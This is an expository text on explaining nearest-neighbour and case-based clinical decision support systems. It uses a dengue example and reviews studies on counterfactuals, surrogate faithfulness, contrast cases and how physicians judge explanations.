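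| Weights | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | depends on the tie | dengue, 2 to 1 | depends on the tie |
| Low platelets 3 | dengue, 1 to 0 | dengue, 3 to 0 | dengue, 3 to 2 |
| Severe joint pain 3 | depends on the tie | chikungunya, 2 to 1 | chikungunya, 3 to 2 |

With equal weights, dengue wins outright only at k = 3, the value the clinic chose. At k = 1 and k = 5 it wins two times in three, depending on which of the tied cases the program picks. A physician who saw only the 2 to 1 vote would not know this, but could see it if a strip across the screen showed the suggestion at each value of k.

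A suggestion that stays the same can still be wrong. The second row is stable only because someone gave platelets a weight of 3, and the third row is nearly as stable but gives the opposite diagnosis. Large values of k also favour whatever disease is common in the case base. If 90 of 100 stored patients had dengue, any k above 20 would produce dengue for every new patient, because at most ten of the neighbours could have another disease. The strip should therefore stop well before the neighbours include most of the case base.

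### Drawing the cases on a map

Some designers prefer to draw the cases as dots on a plane, with similar cases close together. A physician could then see whether the new patient lies inside a cluster of dengue cases, between two clusters or far from all other cases. That last situation is easy to miss in a list of three neighbours, which always has three entries, however distant they are.

A flat map usually can't show all the distances correctly. In the example with equal weights, D1, D3 and C3 are each at distance 1 from the new patient and at distance 2 from one another. On a flat map, all three must lie on a circle of radius 1 around the patient. Two points on that circle are 2 apart only if they are directly opposite each other, so the third can't be 2 away from both. Spacing the three evenly puts them only about 1.73 apart. The distortion usually gets worse with more findings and more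 cases.

Methods for drawing such maps spread the error over all the distances, so a case can appear closer to the patient than one the program ranks higher. To explain a suggestion, it makes more sense to put the patient in the centre and draw every case at its true distance. The rings around the centre are then exact, and the physician can count the neighbours up to the third or fifth. The positions around each ring are still approximate, and the screen should include a note about this, since people naturally read groups of dots as groups of similar patients.

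### Smallest changes and sufficient reasons

A breakdown explains why a stored case is near, but it doesn't directly show which of the patient's own findings the diagnosis depends on. Barceló and colleagues study two kinds of explanation that do.

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the patient's findings that alters the answer. For the new patient, with equal weights and k = 3, that change is a normal platelet count, which brings back the earlier suggestion of chikungunya. No other single change is certain to do this. If either the rash or the joint pain is removed, the suggestion is still dengue, while removing either the fever or the pain behind the eyes produces a tie, and the result depends on how the program breaks it. The physician therefore knows to repeat the platelet count before relying on the suggestion.

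A sufficient reason is a set of findings that fixes the answer whatever the remaining findings are. Barceló and colleagues settle ties in favour of one class. If that class is dengue, then fever and low platelets form a sufficient reason, because the program suggests dengue for all eight combinations of the other three findings. Low platelets and pain behind the eyes form another. If the result must hold under any tie rule, the smallest sufficient reason consists of fever, low platelets and pain behind the eyes.

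Sufficient reasons can reveal that a model is crude. Few physicians would accept fever and low platelets as proof of dengue, since malaria often causes both. The case base has no malaria patients, so this explanation reflects what the program can distinguish more than it reflects the disease. Showing only one of the two shortest reasons could also mislead the physician into concluding that the omitted finding has no influence.

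With five yes/no findings there are 32 possible patients, and a program can check them all. With thirty findings there are more than a billion. Barceló and colleagues proved that whether cleverer methods can avoid such a search depends on the distance measure. In the table, "efficient" means that for a fixed k the computing time grows no faster than some power of the size of the data. "Hard" means that nobody knows a method that stays efficient on every input, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The results are for two classes and odd values of k.

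| Distance | Finding the smallest counterfactual | Checking a sufficient reason, k = 1 | Checking a sufficient reason, k = 3 or more | Finding the smallest sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean (straight-line) distance between measurements | efficient | efficient | efficient | hard |
| Sum of absolute differences between measurements | hard | efficient | hard | hard |
| Number of differing yes/no findings | hard | efficient | hard | hard |

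Straight-line distance is easier to explain formally because the points equally far from two stored cases form a flat surface, so the patients who would get a given answer fill regions with flat sides. Standard optimisation methods can find the nearest point in such a region. With the sum of absolute differences, the surface bends and these methods no longer work. Counting differing findings is therefore one of the harder distances to explain formally, although it is the one a physician can most easily follow.

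Even a method classed as efficient can be slow. The method for straight-line distance essentially tries every group of k stored cases that could be the neighbours, which means about 166 million groups for 1,000 cases and k = 3. Barceló and colleagues also show that, for counterfactuals, the running time probably has to rise steeply with k. If smallest sufficient reasons take too long to compute, a program can instead look for a sufficient set from which no finding can be dropped. It starts with all the findings and removes them one at a time, as long as the remaining findings still fix the answer. This procedure is efficient when checking whether a set is sufficient is efficient, though it may miss a shorter set.

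The experiments are more encouraging than the proofs. On a 2020 laptop, the researchers could compute explanations in under two minutes for data with hundreds of features and up to about a thousand stored cases. In one example, the program correctly classified an image of a handwritten 4, and changing 13 of its 784 pixels changed the answer to 9. All the experiments used k = 1, so they don't cover the larger values of k that clinics would normally use.

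The smallest counterfactual becomes hard to compute when it involves many findings, but a physician would have little use for an explanation that changes twelve symptoms at once. With 30 yes/no findings, a program can test every change to one or two of them by running k-NN 465 times, which takes a computer very little time. If none of these changes alters the suggestion, the program can report that.

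Real systems usually choose among more than two diseases. With k = 1 this makes no difference, because the program can treat all the other diseases as a single class. For k of 3 or more, Barceló and colleagues can extend their method for straight-line distance to any fixed number of diseases, but they leave open whether it can stay efficient as that number grows.

### When every patient is about equally far away

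All of these explanations assume that the nearest cases are clearly nearer than the rest. This may not be true when cases are compared on many findings, an effect known as distance concentration. Barceló and colleagues cite work from as early as 1999 on nearest neighbours in data with many features.

Suppose each finding is present in half the patients, independently of the others. Two patients then differ on half of the $n$ findings on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2$. With 100 findings, the average distance is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, so the nearest of 1,000 stored cases would be at a distance of about 34 and the farthest at about 66. With 10,000 findings, these distances would be about 4,840 and 5,160, so the nearest case would be only about 6% closer than the farthest.

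The effect is weaker in real patients because their findings are related to one another, but irrelevant findings can distort the ranking long before there are thousands of them. Suppose only the five findings in the dengue example matter and the clinic adds 95 that don't. Chance differences on those 95 typically move a distance up or down by about 5, as much as a mismatch on all five relevant findings. A stored patient who differs on all five could easily rank above one who matches on all five. Giving the irrelevant findings low weights solves this if someone knows which ones they are.

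An interface can reveal poor contrast with a small chart of the distances to all stored cases, with the neighbours marked. "Distance 34" or "similarity 0.93" means little without a comparison, and the chart would show whether the neighbours are clearly closer than the other cases. If the third neighbour is at 34 and the fiftieth is at 36, the choice of these three patients was close to arbitrary, and the physician should give their diagnoses little weight.

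When cases are described by many findings, a few stored cases can also become neighbours of very many patients, which researchers call hubness. A case near the middle of the data is slightly closer than average to almost every patient, and when all distances are similar, that small difference is enough to put it on many patients' neighbour lists.

Poorly completed records can become hubs too. If a program compares patients on 1,000 findings, each present in 10% of patients independently, two typical patients differ on 180 of them, because each has about 90 findings that the other lacks. If one stored record is blank and the program treats every blank as "absent", that record differs from a typical patient only on the 100 findings that the patient has. In a case base of ordinary size, the blank record would be the nearest neighbour of almost every patient, and its diagnosis would get a vote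 each time.

Designers can detect hubs by counting how often each stored case appears among the neighbours of the others. With k = 3, the average count is exactly 3 if the program breaks ties so that every list has three entries. A case that appears on 400 lists is easy to spot, and the screen could label it "Among the three nearest cases for 400 of 1,000 stored patients." The case may be a good record of a typical patient, but the physician learns little about the current patient from its presence on the list and has reason to look at the next neighbour as well.

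## When similar cases explain a different model

When a second program looks up neighbours to justify a neural network's answer, those neighbours have no vote in it, whereas even a hub has a vote in a nearest-neighbour system. Suppose a network suggests chikungunya for the patient with the record 11111, and the screen shows C3 beside the answer. The network would have given the same answer if nobody had looked up C3, even though C3 looks like a reason for that answer.

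*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) credits explanation by similar cases to a 1999 paper by Caruana and colleagues. Usually, a program finds the most similar stored examples by comparing the numbers a trained network computes between its input and its answer. Because physicians are used to reasoning from past cases, a retrieved case could persuade them even if it had nothing to do with the answer.

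### A surrogate chosen for agreement

*Design, implementation, and evaluation of the computer-aided clinical decision support system* (Miyachi, Ishii and Torigoe, 2023) describes a Japanese program that ranks possible diseases from a patient's findings. A single physician coded all of the roughly 26,000 cases in its case base, which came from textbooks, articles and case reports. Each case lists the confirmed disease and the alternatives, with a score for each. One case of acute HIV infection gives HIV 17.1 points, acute hepatitis 12.1, toxoplasmosis 11.3 and dengue 10.4. A neural network learns to produce such ranked lists for new patients.

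The network can't point to the cases behind its answer. Miyachi, Ishii and Torigoe (2024), in *Evidence-based XAI of clinical decision support systems for differential diagnosis*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, therefore add a k-NN surrogate, which works from the same cases. For each patient, the system goes through five steps:

1. The network ranks the diseases.
2. The k-NN program makes ten rankings of its own, from the nearest case alone, the nearest two, and so on up to ten. Closer cases count for more.
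3. It measures how well each of the ten rankings agrees with the network's.
4. It keeps the value of k with the best agreement.
5. The screen shows the cases behind that ranking, with links to the literature they came from.

One such case, from a textbook, describes a patient with a painful, swollen, red leg. Its entry gives the page numbers, the diagnosis (cellulitis, a skin infection), two alternatives and the tests that helped tell them apart. A physician can look up the page and judge the comparison, which most lists of neighbours don't allow.

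The measure of agreement is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. In its simplest form it is

$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_i g_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i g^*_i / \log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $g_i$ is the network's score for the disease that the surrogate ranks in place $i$, and $g^*_i$ is the network's $i$-th highest score. The logarithm gives the top places the most weight, and identical rankings score 1. Suppose the network gives dengue 3 points, chikungunya 2 and malaria 1. A surrogate that swaps the first two scores 0.92, and one that reverses the list scores 0.79. An NDCG of 0.88 therefore doesn't mean that 88% of the ranking agrees.

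The same measure can compare a ranking with the diagnoses in the literature, in which case $g$ comes from the scores in the case base. The table gives both comparisons. "Best fixed k" is the highest value that any single k reached in that row.

| Comparison | Part of the list | Network | k-NN, best fixed k | k-NN, k chosen for each patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the literature's diagnoses | whole list | 0.6684 | 0.5791 | 0.6264 |
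| With the literature's diagnoses | first place | 0.4609 | 0.3597 | 0.4361 |
| With the network's ranking | whole list | | 0.8426 | 0.8800 |
| With the network's ranking | first place | | 0.7040 | 0.8654 |
| With the network's ranking | top ten | | 0.6801 | 0.7566 |

Miyachi and colleagues conclude that choosing k improves both the surrogate's predictions and its explanations. The predictions do improve by their measure, though the surrogate remains less accurate than the network. The claim about explanations depends on treating agreement as a measure of their quality.

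### Agreement and faithfulness

Choosing the best of ten rankings for each patient can't lower the average agreement on the whole list, because the highest of ten scores is never lower than the score of any fixed one. Agreement rose from 0.8426 to 0.8800, and it therefore could not have fallen, whatever the network does internally. The improvement in accuracy was not guaranteed, but the network is more accurate than k-NN, so a surrogate selected to resemble the network gains some of its accuracy.

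Changing k doesn't bring in better-matched cases either, because the program has one list of cases ordered by distance and k only sets where the list stops. In the dengue example with equal weights, D1, D3 and C3 tie as the patient's nearest cases, and k = 3 gives dengue. If the network suggests chikungunya and the tie rule puts C3 first, choosing k to match the network's suggestion gives k = 1. The physician then sees C3 but not the two dengue cases that match the patient equally well.

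This selection makes the explanation look more faithful without evidence that it is. The surrogate compares the coded findings directly and uses nothing from inside the network. Two methods can also reach the same ranking for different reasons.

A test case in the 2023 paper shows how this could matter. The patient had endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining, and a history of hepatitis C. The treating doctors focused on the hepatitis and first diagnosed mixed cryoglobulinaemia, in which abnormal blood proteins damage small vessels. Given all 18 findings, the network also ranked that misdiagnosis first and endocarditis third. Miyachi and colleagues count this as a success because the right disease was in the top ten. But a surrogate selected to agree with that list would favour whichever cut-off best supports the misdiagnosis.

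A safer display would keep k fixed, show the two rankings side by side and flag patients for whom they differ, giving the physician a reason to look again. *Can AI Clinical Decision Support System show Evidence and Humility?* (Miyachi, Ishii and Torigoe, 2024) also proposes using the surrogate to express uncertainty.

### Neighbours inside the network

A program can find similar cases that better reflect the network by measuring distance in the network's embedding. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh et al., 2021) does this for a network that classifies single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) as normal or as one of three rhythm disturbances (supraventricular ectopic, ventricular ectopic or fusion).

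The network's final hidden layer turns each heartbeat into 32 numbers. The program computes these for all 81,123 training heartbeats and finds the 50 whose numbers are closest, by straight-line distance, to those of the new one. The physician sees a bar chart of the 50 labels, a row of dots in order of similarity, and the recordings drawn on top of one another. The overlaid curves look almost like a single line if the neighbours are consistent and tangled if they vary.

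This interface finds 50 neighbours in a space that the network has learned and predicts the label that most of them have, so the neighbours do determine the prediction. *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arrangement and reports that a few training examples can account for each prediction with no loss of accuracy compared with the original network. Such designs can pass the test in *Wrapper Boxes* (2023), which counts an explanation as complete if it includes every stored example that supported the prediction. An explanation that needs 50 heartbeats is faithful, but its length makes it hard to take in.

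A physician can then inspect the neighbours' vote but not the embedding, and so can see that two heartbeats ended up close together without learning why. Suresh and colleagues' second tool, an editor, addresses this by letting the physician stretch, compress, amplify or dampen all or part of the recording. The program then finds the neighbours again, and lines on the screen connect those that appear both before and after the change. One participant suspected that a heartbeat was classified as ventricular because it was narrow, stretched it, and saw the neighbours change mostly to normal ones.

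### The heartbeat study

Eleven physicians and three medical students tried the interface. They judged 12 heartbeats in each of three conditions, and the prediction was wrong for four of the 12. In one condition they saw the neighbours. In another they saw the predicted probability and a feature attribution, which highlighted the parts of the recording that most influenced the network's prediction. These two conditions came first, in random order. In the third, they had both the neighbours and the editor. The table shows how often participants agreed with the prediction.

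| Prediction | Feature attribution | Neighbours | Neighbours and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

When shown highlighted regions, participants agreed with wrong predictions slightly more often than with correct ones. Seven of the 14 first leaned towards the right answer, then persuaded themselves that the wrong one was correct. When shown neighbours, they could compare examples of each type. One participant rejected a prediction of normal after noticing that the neighbours labelled normal had a P wave (a small bump before the main spike) while the new heartbeat had none.

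The drop in acceptance of wrong predictions, from 73% to 48%, is large, but it rests on only 56 judgements per condition, and the participants came from the researchers' own contacts. The study counted "not sure" as disagreement, and participants who did not agree often wanted more information about the patient. The result therefore shows that participants accepted fewer wrong predictions, but not that they made more correct diagnoses. Ten participants used the editor to test ideas about the model, but it did not lower acceptance any further.

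Some neighbours confused the participants, and Suresh and colleagues suspect that the training data was the cause. Only 2.7% of the heartbeats were supraventricular and 0.8% were fusion beats, and the network classified about 70% of each correctly, compared with 99.6% of normal ones. Edits that should have turned a heartbeat into a rare type sometimes led the network to classify it as normal instead. None of the participants thought of the shortage of examples until the researchers explained it, so the interface also needed an input explanation describing the training data. The physicians who labelled the data had also seen the heartbeats before and after each one, so some nearly identical recordings had different labels with no visible reason for the difference.

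### Testing whether the cases mattered

The simplest test checks whether the nearest stored case has the label that the network predicts. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, ran it on two standard image sets, one of handwritten digits and one of objects and animals. In the network's last layer, the two labels agreed for 99.8% of the digits and 88.1% of the other images. In the first layer, agreement on the second set was only 32.8%, so whether the neighbours even appear to support the prediction depends on the layer used.

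A stricter version groups all patients who have the same nearest case. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) calls an explanation consistent to the extent that everyone who receives it gets the same prediction. If two patients have C3 as their nearest case, but the network predicts chikungunya for one and dengue for the other, C3 can't be a sufficient reason for either prediction. A hospital could run this check on past patients without retraining anything.

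Both tests measure agreement, though, and a network can agree with a case that had no influence on it. To measure influence, Yadav and Chaudhuri took 500 test images, removed each image's nearest neighbours from the training data, and retrained the network from scratch. For the digits, at most 1% of the predictions changed, whether they removed one neighbour or twenty. The neighbours agreed with the network almost every time but had little influence on its predictions, presumably because it could learn the same thing from thousands of other digits.

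For the objects and animals, between 19% and 23% of the predictions changed. Removing one image had about the same effect as removing twenty, and a single image among tens of thousands is unlikely to decide a fifth of the cases. Retraining a network from a new random start also changes some predictions, and the experiment did not remove random images for comparison, so much of the 20% may be noise of this kind.

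Medical data could behave differently. If a disease has only two stored cases, retraining the network without one of them might well change its answer for the next patient. But retraining for each patient is too slow for a clinic.

### Language models that retrieve patients

When a language model receives similar patients as part of its input, it is much easier to test whether they influence its output, because the designer can swap them for other patients and run the model again.

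*Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (Shafiq, Dang and colleagues, 2026) does this with PRISM, a system for emergency departments. PRISM answers 1,443 yes/no questions about a patient, of which 1,428 are about whether a particular diagnosis will be on record at discharge. It finds the three past visits with the most similar measurements and, separately, the three with the most similar electrocardiograms. It then averages the embeddings within each group and passes the two averages to the language model, which never receives a neighbour's record or diagnosis.

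Replacing the real neighbours with random patients lowered the AUROC, averaged over the four groups of questions, by 0.97 points on a scale of 100. Blanking out the neighbours lowered it by 0.99 points, so nearly all of the benefit came from the patients being similar. The benefit was small, and Shafiq and colleagues could not establish that it held across the individual questions (p = 0.067). The effect was larger on data from a second hospital, after further training there. AUROC was 86.1 with real neighbours, 83.0 with none and 82.8 with random ones.

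Swapping the neighbours for random patients gives better evidence than agreement does, because the answers changed when the neighbours did. However, the results are averages over thousands of visits, and the neighbours may have made no difference for the patient on the screen. A program could repeat the swap for that patient and report the result: "With these three patients, dengue 70%. With random patients, dengue 68%." A physician would then know that the cases are worth reading as background but hardly affected the model's answer. Leaving out one neighbour at a time would show which ones affected it.

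Even a case that passes this test is hard to interpret in PRISM. A display could name the three visits behind each average, but the physician would read the full records, while the model received only the average of their embeddings. A detail that seems to the physician to be the obvious link may have been lost in the averaging.

Other systems search for whole patient cases. *MED-COPILOT* (2026) describes a medical assistant that searches 36,000 of them using keywords and embeddings. Half come from intensive care records and half from a simulator, rewritten in the same format, so the display would have to mark the simulated ones. The swap test would work here too. A designer could also change only the recorded diagnosis in a retrieved case. If the answer changes with it, the model relies more on that diagnosis than on the findings.

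### Explanations written after the ranking

Some systems are designed so that the explanation cannot influence the diagnostic suggestions. Islam, Jamal and Alkhathlan (2026), in *Rare-Disease Diagnosis on the ZebraMap Multimodal Case Report Dataset*, built a pipeline that ranks 1,727 rare diseases and tested it on 10,895 published cases. The pipeline combines a word-based classifier with text search, embeddings and image captions. Once the ranking is final, a language model writes an explanation with matching findings, alternatives and suggested tests.

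The main measure of accuracy is the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. A case scores 1 if the correct disease comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/10 if it comes tenth, and the MRR is the average over all cases. Recall@10 is the share of cases with the correct disease in the first ten places. Citation coverage describes the explanation:

$$\text{citation coverage} = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{number of evidence items}}{4}\right)$$

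Islam and colleagues also tried a variant that adds excerpts from training cases of each candidate disease to both the ranking and the explanation. They scored explanations for 256 cases.

| System | MRR | Recall@10 | Citation coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier alone | 0.4200 | 0.6279 | no explanation |
| Pipeline with explanations | 0.3905 | 0.5507 | 0.7334 |
| Pipeline with supporting cases | 0.3549 | 0.5086 | 0.9961 |

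Compared with the classifier alone, the pipeline loses the correct disease from the top ten for about 840 more test patients, and adding the supporting cases loses it for roughly another 460. That is a large loss in exchange for a citation coverage of 0.9961, because the formula counts pieces of evidence without checking their relevance, so four excerpts about the wrong disease would score 1. The "usefulness" score also rose, from 3.87 to 4.23 out of 5, but a program computes it from the length of the explanation and the number of citations and alternatives. Islam and colleagues state that no clinician has validated these scores.

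Their measure of faithfulness has a similar weakness. It removes the cited excerpts from the patient's case report and measures how much this reduces the report's word overlap with the disease description. It doesn't rerun the ranking, so it can't detect whether the excerpts affected the diagnosis. The language model that writes the explanation also doesn't receive the classifier's word weights, although the classifier contributes 55% of the weight in the final score. It can describe why the disease fits the patient, but it lacks the information to explain why the pipeline ranked that disease first.

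Similar cases are also scarcest for diseases with little training data, where physicians might want them most. For diseases with one to four training cases, the pipeline put the correct answer in the top ten only 21% of the time. With so few cases, a search for supporting examples will often return patients who had a different disease.

Islam and colleagues suspect that the supporting cases harmed the ranking because their vocabulary also matched competing diseases. They suggest using the cases only in the explanation. This would probably restore the accuracy, but the cases would have no part in the diagnosis. The screen could still show them under a heading such as "Published cases of this disease", as long as it doesn't present them as the reason for the suggestion.

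## Explaining the output: from neighbours to a ranked diagnosis

In a nearest-neighbour program, the similar cases do decide the suggestion. For the patient with the corrected platelet count, D1 and D3 outvote C3 by 2 to 1, so the ranked list puts dengue first and chikungunya second. A vote of 3 to 0 can produce the same list, so the physician needs to see the count as well as the order. The physician also needs to see how close each neighbour is. Here all three are at distance 1, so the chikungunya patient resembles the new patient as closely as the two dengue patients do.

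The table compares five ways to display this result, with equal weights and k = 3.

| Display | What the physician sees | What the physician can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Closest case alone | D1, D3 or C3, depending on the tie rule | the other two votes |
| All k neighbours | two dengue cases and one chikungunya case, all at distance 1 | which findings matched |
| Findings side by side | the same cases, with the one mismatch in each | whether a mismatch matters clinically |
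| Closest case plus contrast case | D1 or D3 next to C3 | the vote count |
| Written rationale | a few sentences in favour of dengue | whatever the text omits |

A program that shows only the closest case might put C3, a chikungunya patient, next to a suggestion of dengue. Designers can prevent this by searching only among cases with the suggested diagnosis, but every case shown will then match the suggestion, even when the suggestion is wrong. This is misleading if the screen doesn't show that the search was restricted. For three cases, the restricted search returns D1, D3 and D2, so the 2 to 1 vote looks unanimous. C3 is left out even though it is closer to the patient than D2.

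### Why a less typical case can persuade more

D1 and D3 are equally close to the patient, but D3 is stronger evidence for dengue if the physician regards pain behind the eyes as a sign of dengue and severe joint pain as a sign of chikungunya. D1 had no severe joint pain, so the physician can object that D1 was a clearer case of dengue than the current patient. D3 had severe joint pain and no pain behind the eyes, yet still had dengue. The current patient has one more sign of dengue than D3 did, and so probably has it too. This reasoning from a weaker case to a stronger one is called an a fortiori argument.

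In *KLEOR*, Cummins and Bridge (2006) illustrate a fortiori explanation with drink-driving. To convince a friend that she is over the limit, it helps to mention someone of the same sex and weight who drank less and was still over it. If cases are points in space, a decision boundary separates those that get one answer from those that get the other. The a fortiori case lies between the new case and that boundary, while the nearest neighbour may lie on the other side of the new case, farther from the boundary and among more typical cases.

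An earlier method finds such cases by having experts specify, for every finding and every diagnosis, how much a difference in each direction adds to the argument. A program with 69 variables and ten diseases could need 690 of these judgements. Cummins and Bridge's method doesn't need them. Its simplest version takes the nearest case with a different diagnosis, which is C3 in the example, then looks for the case with the suggested diagnosis that is most similar to C3. D1 and D3 each differ from C3 on two findings, so this version can't choose between them. An expert's judgements would select D3 because joint pain favours chikungunya, but the method doesn't have that information.

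There is little evidence that a fortiori cases persuade people. Cummins and Bridge cite an experiment in which an expert preferred them to the nearest neighbour in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the nearest neighbour was identical to the new case. In their own experiment, 30 staff and students compared pairs of explanations for predictions about drinkers in Dublin pubs. Of these, 27 found the simplest version of the new method more convincing than the expert-based one, two found it less convincing, and one was undecided. But the experiment didn't compare either method with the nearest neighbour. All the predictions were also correct, so the results don't show whether a well-chosen case would be just as convincing when the prediction is wrong.

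A chikungunya patient wrongly recorded in the case base as having dengue will look like a dengue case with unusually weak evidence, which makes an ideal a fortiori argument. The earlier check for mislabelled cases would flag D3, so the case that most strongly supports dengue is also the one whose diagnosis most needs checking.

### The bronchiolitis system

Doyle's 2005 doctoral thesis, *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, describes a program that uses this kind of explanation in treating bronchiolitis, a viral infection of young children. Doctors at Kern Medical Center in California evaluated it on real patients during the bronchiolitis season. The program recommends admitting a child to hospital or sending the child home, so it supports a treatment decision, not a diagnosis. Each recommendation comes with a past case, a short text comparing that case with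 the child, and an estimate of confidence.

*An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System* (Doyle and Cunningham, 2006) concludes that such explanations made the program more useful to practitioners. According to a summary in *Cases are King* (Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, 2023), participants favoured a fortiori cases for bronchiolitis but not for two other tasks, including judging whether drinkers were over the limit. Doyle's group suspected this was because bronchiolitis is more complex, so people can't easily tell whether each difference supports or weakens the conclusion.

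*Comparison of the Evaluations of a Case-Based Reasoning Decision Support Tool* (Walsh, Doyle and colleagues, 2008) examined whether different doctors found the same explanations useful. The clinicians who had treated 109 children rated the program's output, and two specialists in paediatric emergency medicine rated it from the records. The table gives their agreement as kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

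| Question | Treating clinicians and specialist 1 | Treating clinicians and specialist 2 | The two specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you agree with the recommendation? | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Was the past case useful? | 0.36 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Was the text useful? | 0.21 | 0.04 | −0.04 |

The doctors agreed moderately about what to do with the child, but the two specialists agreed no better than chance about whether the past case helped. Testing a display on one or two experts therefore tells a designer little about what other physicians will think of it. The treating clinicians also gave higher ratings than the specialists. They received the output only on their next shift so that it wouldn't influence their decisions, which means their ratings measure how useful it seemed afterwards.

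A sample printout also shows how hard it is to find a clean a fortiori case. The program recommends admission because an older child who responded better to treatment still had to be admitted. But as the printout shows, that child also had lower oxygen levels and more laboured breathing before treatment, which made admission more likely. If two patients differ on five findings, and each difference is independently equally likely to point either way, the stored case has only a 1 in 32 chance of having the weaker evidence on all five.

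The text also describes the new patient's heart rate after treatment as lower than the other child's, but the table above it gives 129 for both. Rounding may explain the discrepancy, but a reader could notice it only because the printout included the side-by-side table as well as the text.

### Contrast cases and lower ratings

A contrast case is a similar past case with a different diagnosis. In the example, C3 would make the physician consider whether the platelet count is enough to distinguish this patient from someone with chikungunya. The participants in Gates and colleagues' study did not welcome contrast cases.

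Gates and colleagues used the drink-driving task and analysed the answers of 89 people, about 90% of whom had a background in science or technology. Each person saw 12 predictions with four kinds of explanation: the closest case alone, with a table of similarities and differences, with the same comparison in words, and with a contrast case. Participants rated on a five-point scale how well the explanation helped them assess the system's decision, how convincing it was, and whether they would trust the system in future.

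All four displays had average ratings above the middle of the scale, but the display with the contrast case was rated lowest on all three questions. It differed most clearly from the comparison table, which scored about 0.4 points higher for helping to assess the decision and about 0.3 higher for trust. The study found no significant differences among the three displays without a contrast case, so it doesn't show that adding a table improves on the closest case alone. Whether people entered all the details at once or answered the system's questions one by one also made no difference.

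These ratings do not show that contrast cases are a bad idea, because about half of the 12 predictions were wrong and the participants didn't know which ones. Seeing a similar drinker with the opposite result is a good reason to be less convinced, which is the desired effect when the prediction is wrong. Gates and colleagues found that a prediction's correctness affected the ratings, but they don't report whether contrast cases lowered ratings more for wrong predictions than for correct ones. That comparison would have shown whether participants used the contrast case to spot errors or just disliked the extra information.

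Doyle's group had earlier found that contrast cases had little effect overall but were useful when participants thought the recommendation was wrong. This suggests putting the contrast case where a doubtful physician will look for it. Its value for diagnosis depends on whether physicians make fewer errors with it, which ratings can't measure.

### Written rationales and similar patients

More recently, Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, compared similar patients with other kinds of explanation. They surveyed 32 clinicians in the United States, of whom 25 were nurses and three were physicians. The model predicted from an admission note whether a patient in intensive care would die in hospital. Participants saw one example of each of four explanations:

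- words that a separate method, LIME, identified as influential by changing the note and observing the prediction
- words to which the model itself gave the most weight
- the three most similar past patients, with matching terms in one colour and other terms in another
- three reasons for and three against the prediction, written by the language model GPT-4

Fifteen participants preferred the written reasons and 12 preferred LIME. Similar patients came last for use in real clinical settings, with a reported average rank of 4 out of 4. That average would mean every participant ranked them last, but the first-place votes allow for five participants who ranked them first. But when asked which explanations increased their trust, many more participants chose similar patients or written reasons than either kind of highlighting.

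Participants may have wanted text they could read quickly and past patients they could check it against. Seven found the similar patients clinically helpful, for example in planning treatment, but 14 saw room for improvement, such as closer matches on the main complaint. The program retrieved only patients whose outcome matched the prediction, so when the prediction was death, it could never show a similar patient who had survived. The trust that the display inspired is therefore weak evidence that the prediction was reliable.

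Hou and Wang recommend combining written reasons with retrieved patients. In their study, GPT-4 received the note and the prediction but had no access to the predicting model's workings, so the reasons it gave might not reflect how that model reached the prediction. A nearest-neighbour program can produce written reasons without a language model by filling in a template from the vote: "Two of the three closest patients had dengue. Both had low platelets, like this patient. The third was equally close, had chikungunya and did not have low platelets." This text is faithful as long as the template always includes the votes against the suggestion.

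Linking the text to the records would make the text easier to check. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DIAGLINK*, did this for a system that combines a language model with a graph of medical knowledge. Clinicians told them that a diagnosis alone was not enough. The physician's screen shows the patient's history, the graph and the written reasoning in three columns, and selecting a symptom in one highlights it in the others. In the dengue example, clicking on "low platelets" in the text could highlight the platelet results of all three neighbours.

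### What paediatricians asked for

In *Human-centered XAI* (2021), Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues started from physicians' questions. They gave six experienced paediatricians the file of an invented seven-year-old with signs of ADHD. The paediatricians then rated 20 kinds of information that a diagnostic system could provide, once for a system that suggested ADHD and once for a system that found nothing abnormal.

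All six paediatricians rated seven items as important or very important in both situations: what information the system had used, what supported the diagnosis, what contradicted it, which other diagnoses were possible, how certain the system was, what further information would make it more certain, and how well it performed on similar cases. The similar cases themselves were not among the seven, and the paediatricians expected them to matter less as they got used to the system. They expected the evidence for and against the diagnosis, and the system's certainty, to remain important.

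A nearest-neighbour program can answer the question about performance by diagnosing each neighbour again as if it were a new patient. With k = 3, it gets two of the three right (D1 and C3) but calls D3 chikungunya. A real program would need a larger group, perhaps the 50 closest cases, to give a meaningful figure.

In a second session, the same paediatricians rated 12 screen designs. The only one that all six agreed would improve their decisions compares the patient with similar cases. Each finding has a vertical axis, and each patient is a line that crosses the axes at that patient's values. The physician can narrow or widen the range on any axis to change which cases count as similar. But physicians could keep narrowing the ranges until only the cases that support their first impression remain. The study used mock-ups and a single invented patient, so it doesn't show whether this would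 happen or whether decisions would improve.

### What a confidence figure measures

The paediatricians wanted to know how certain the system was, and one of Hou and Wang's participants asked for percentages too. The easiest figure to give for k-NN is the vote share, the proportion of neighbours with the suggested diagnosis. For the corrected record, it is two out of three, or 67%.

That percentage is much less precise than it looks. If the three neighbours were a random sample of all patients like this one, two dengue cases out of three would give a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 99% for the true proportion. Vote share also ignores distance unless the program weights the votes, so three distant neighbours with the same diagnosis can give 100%.

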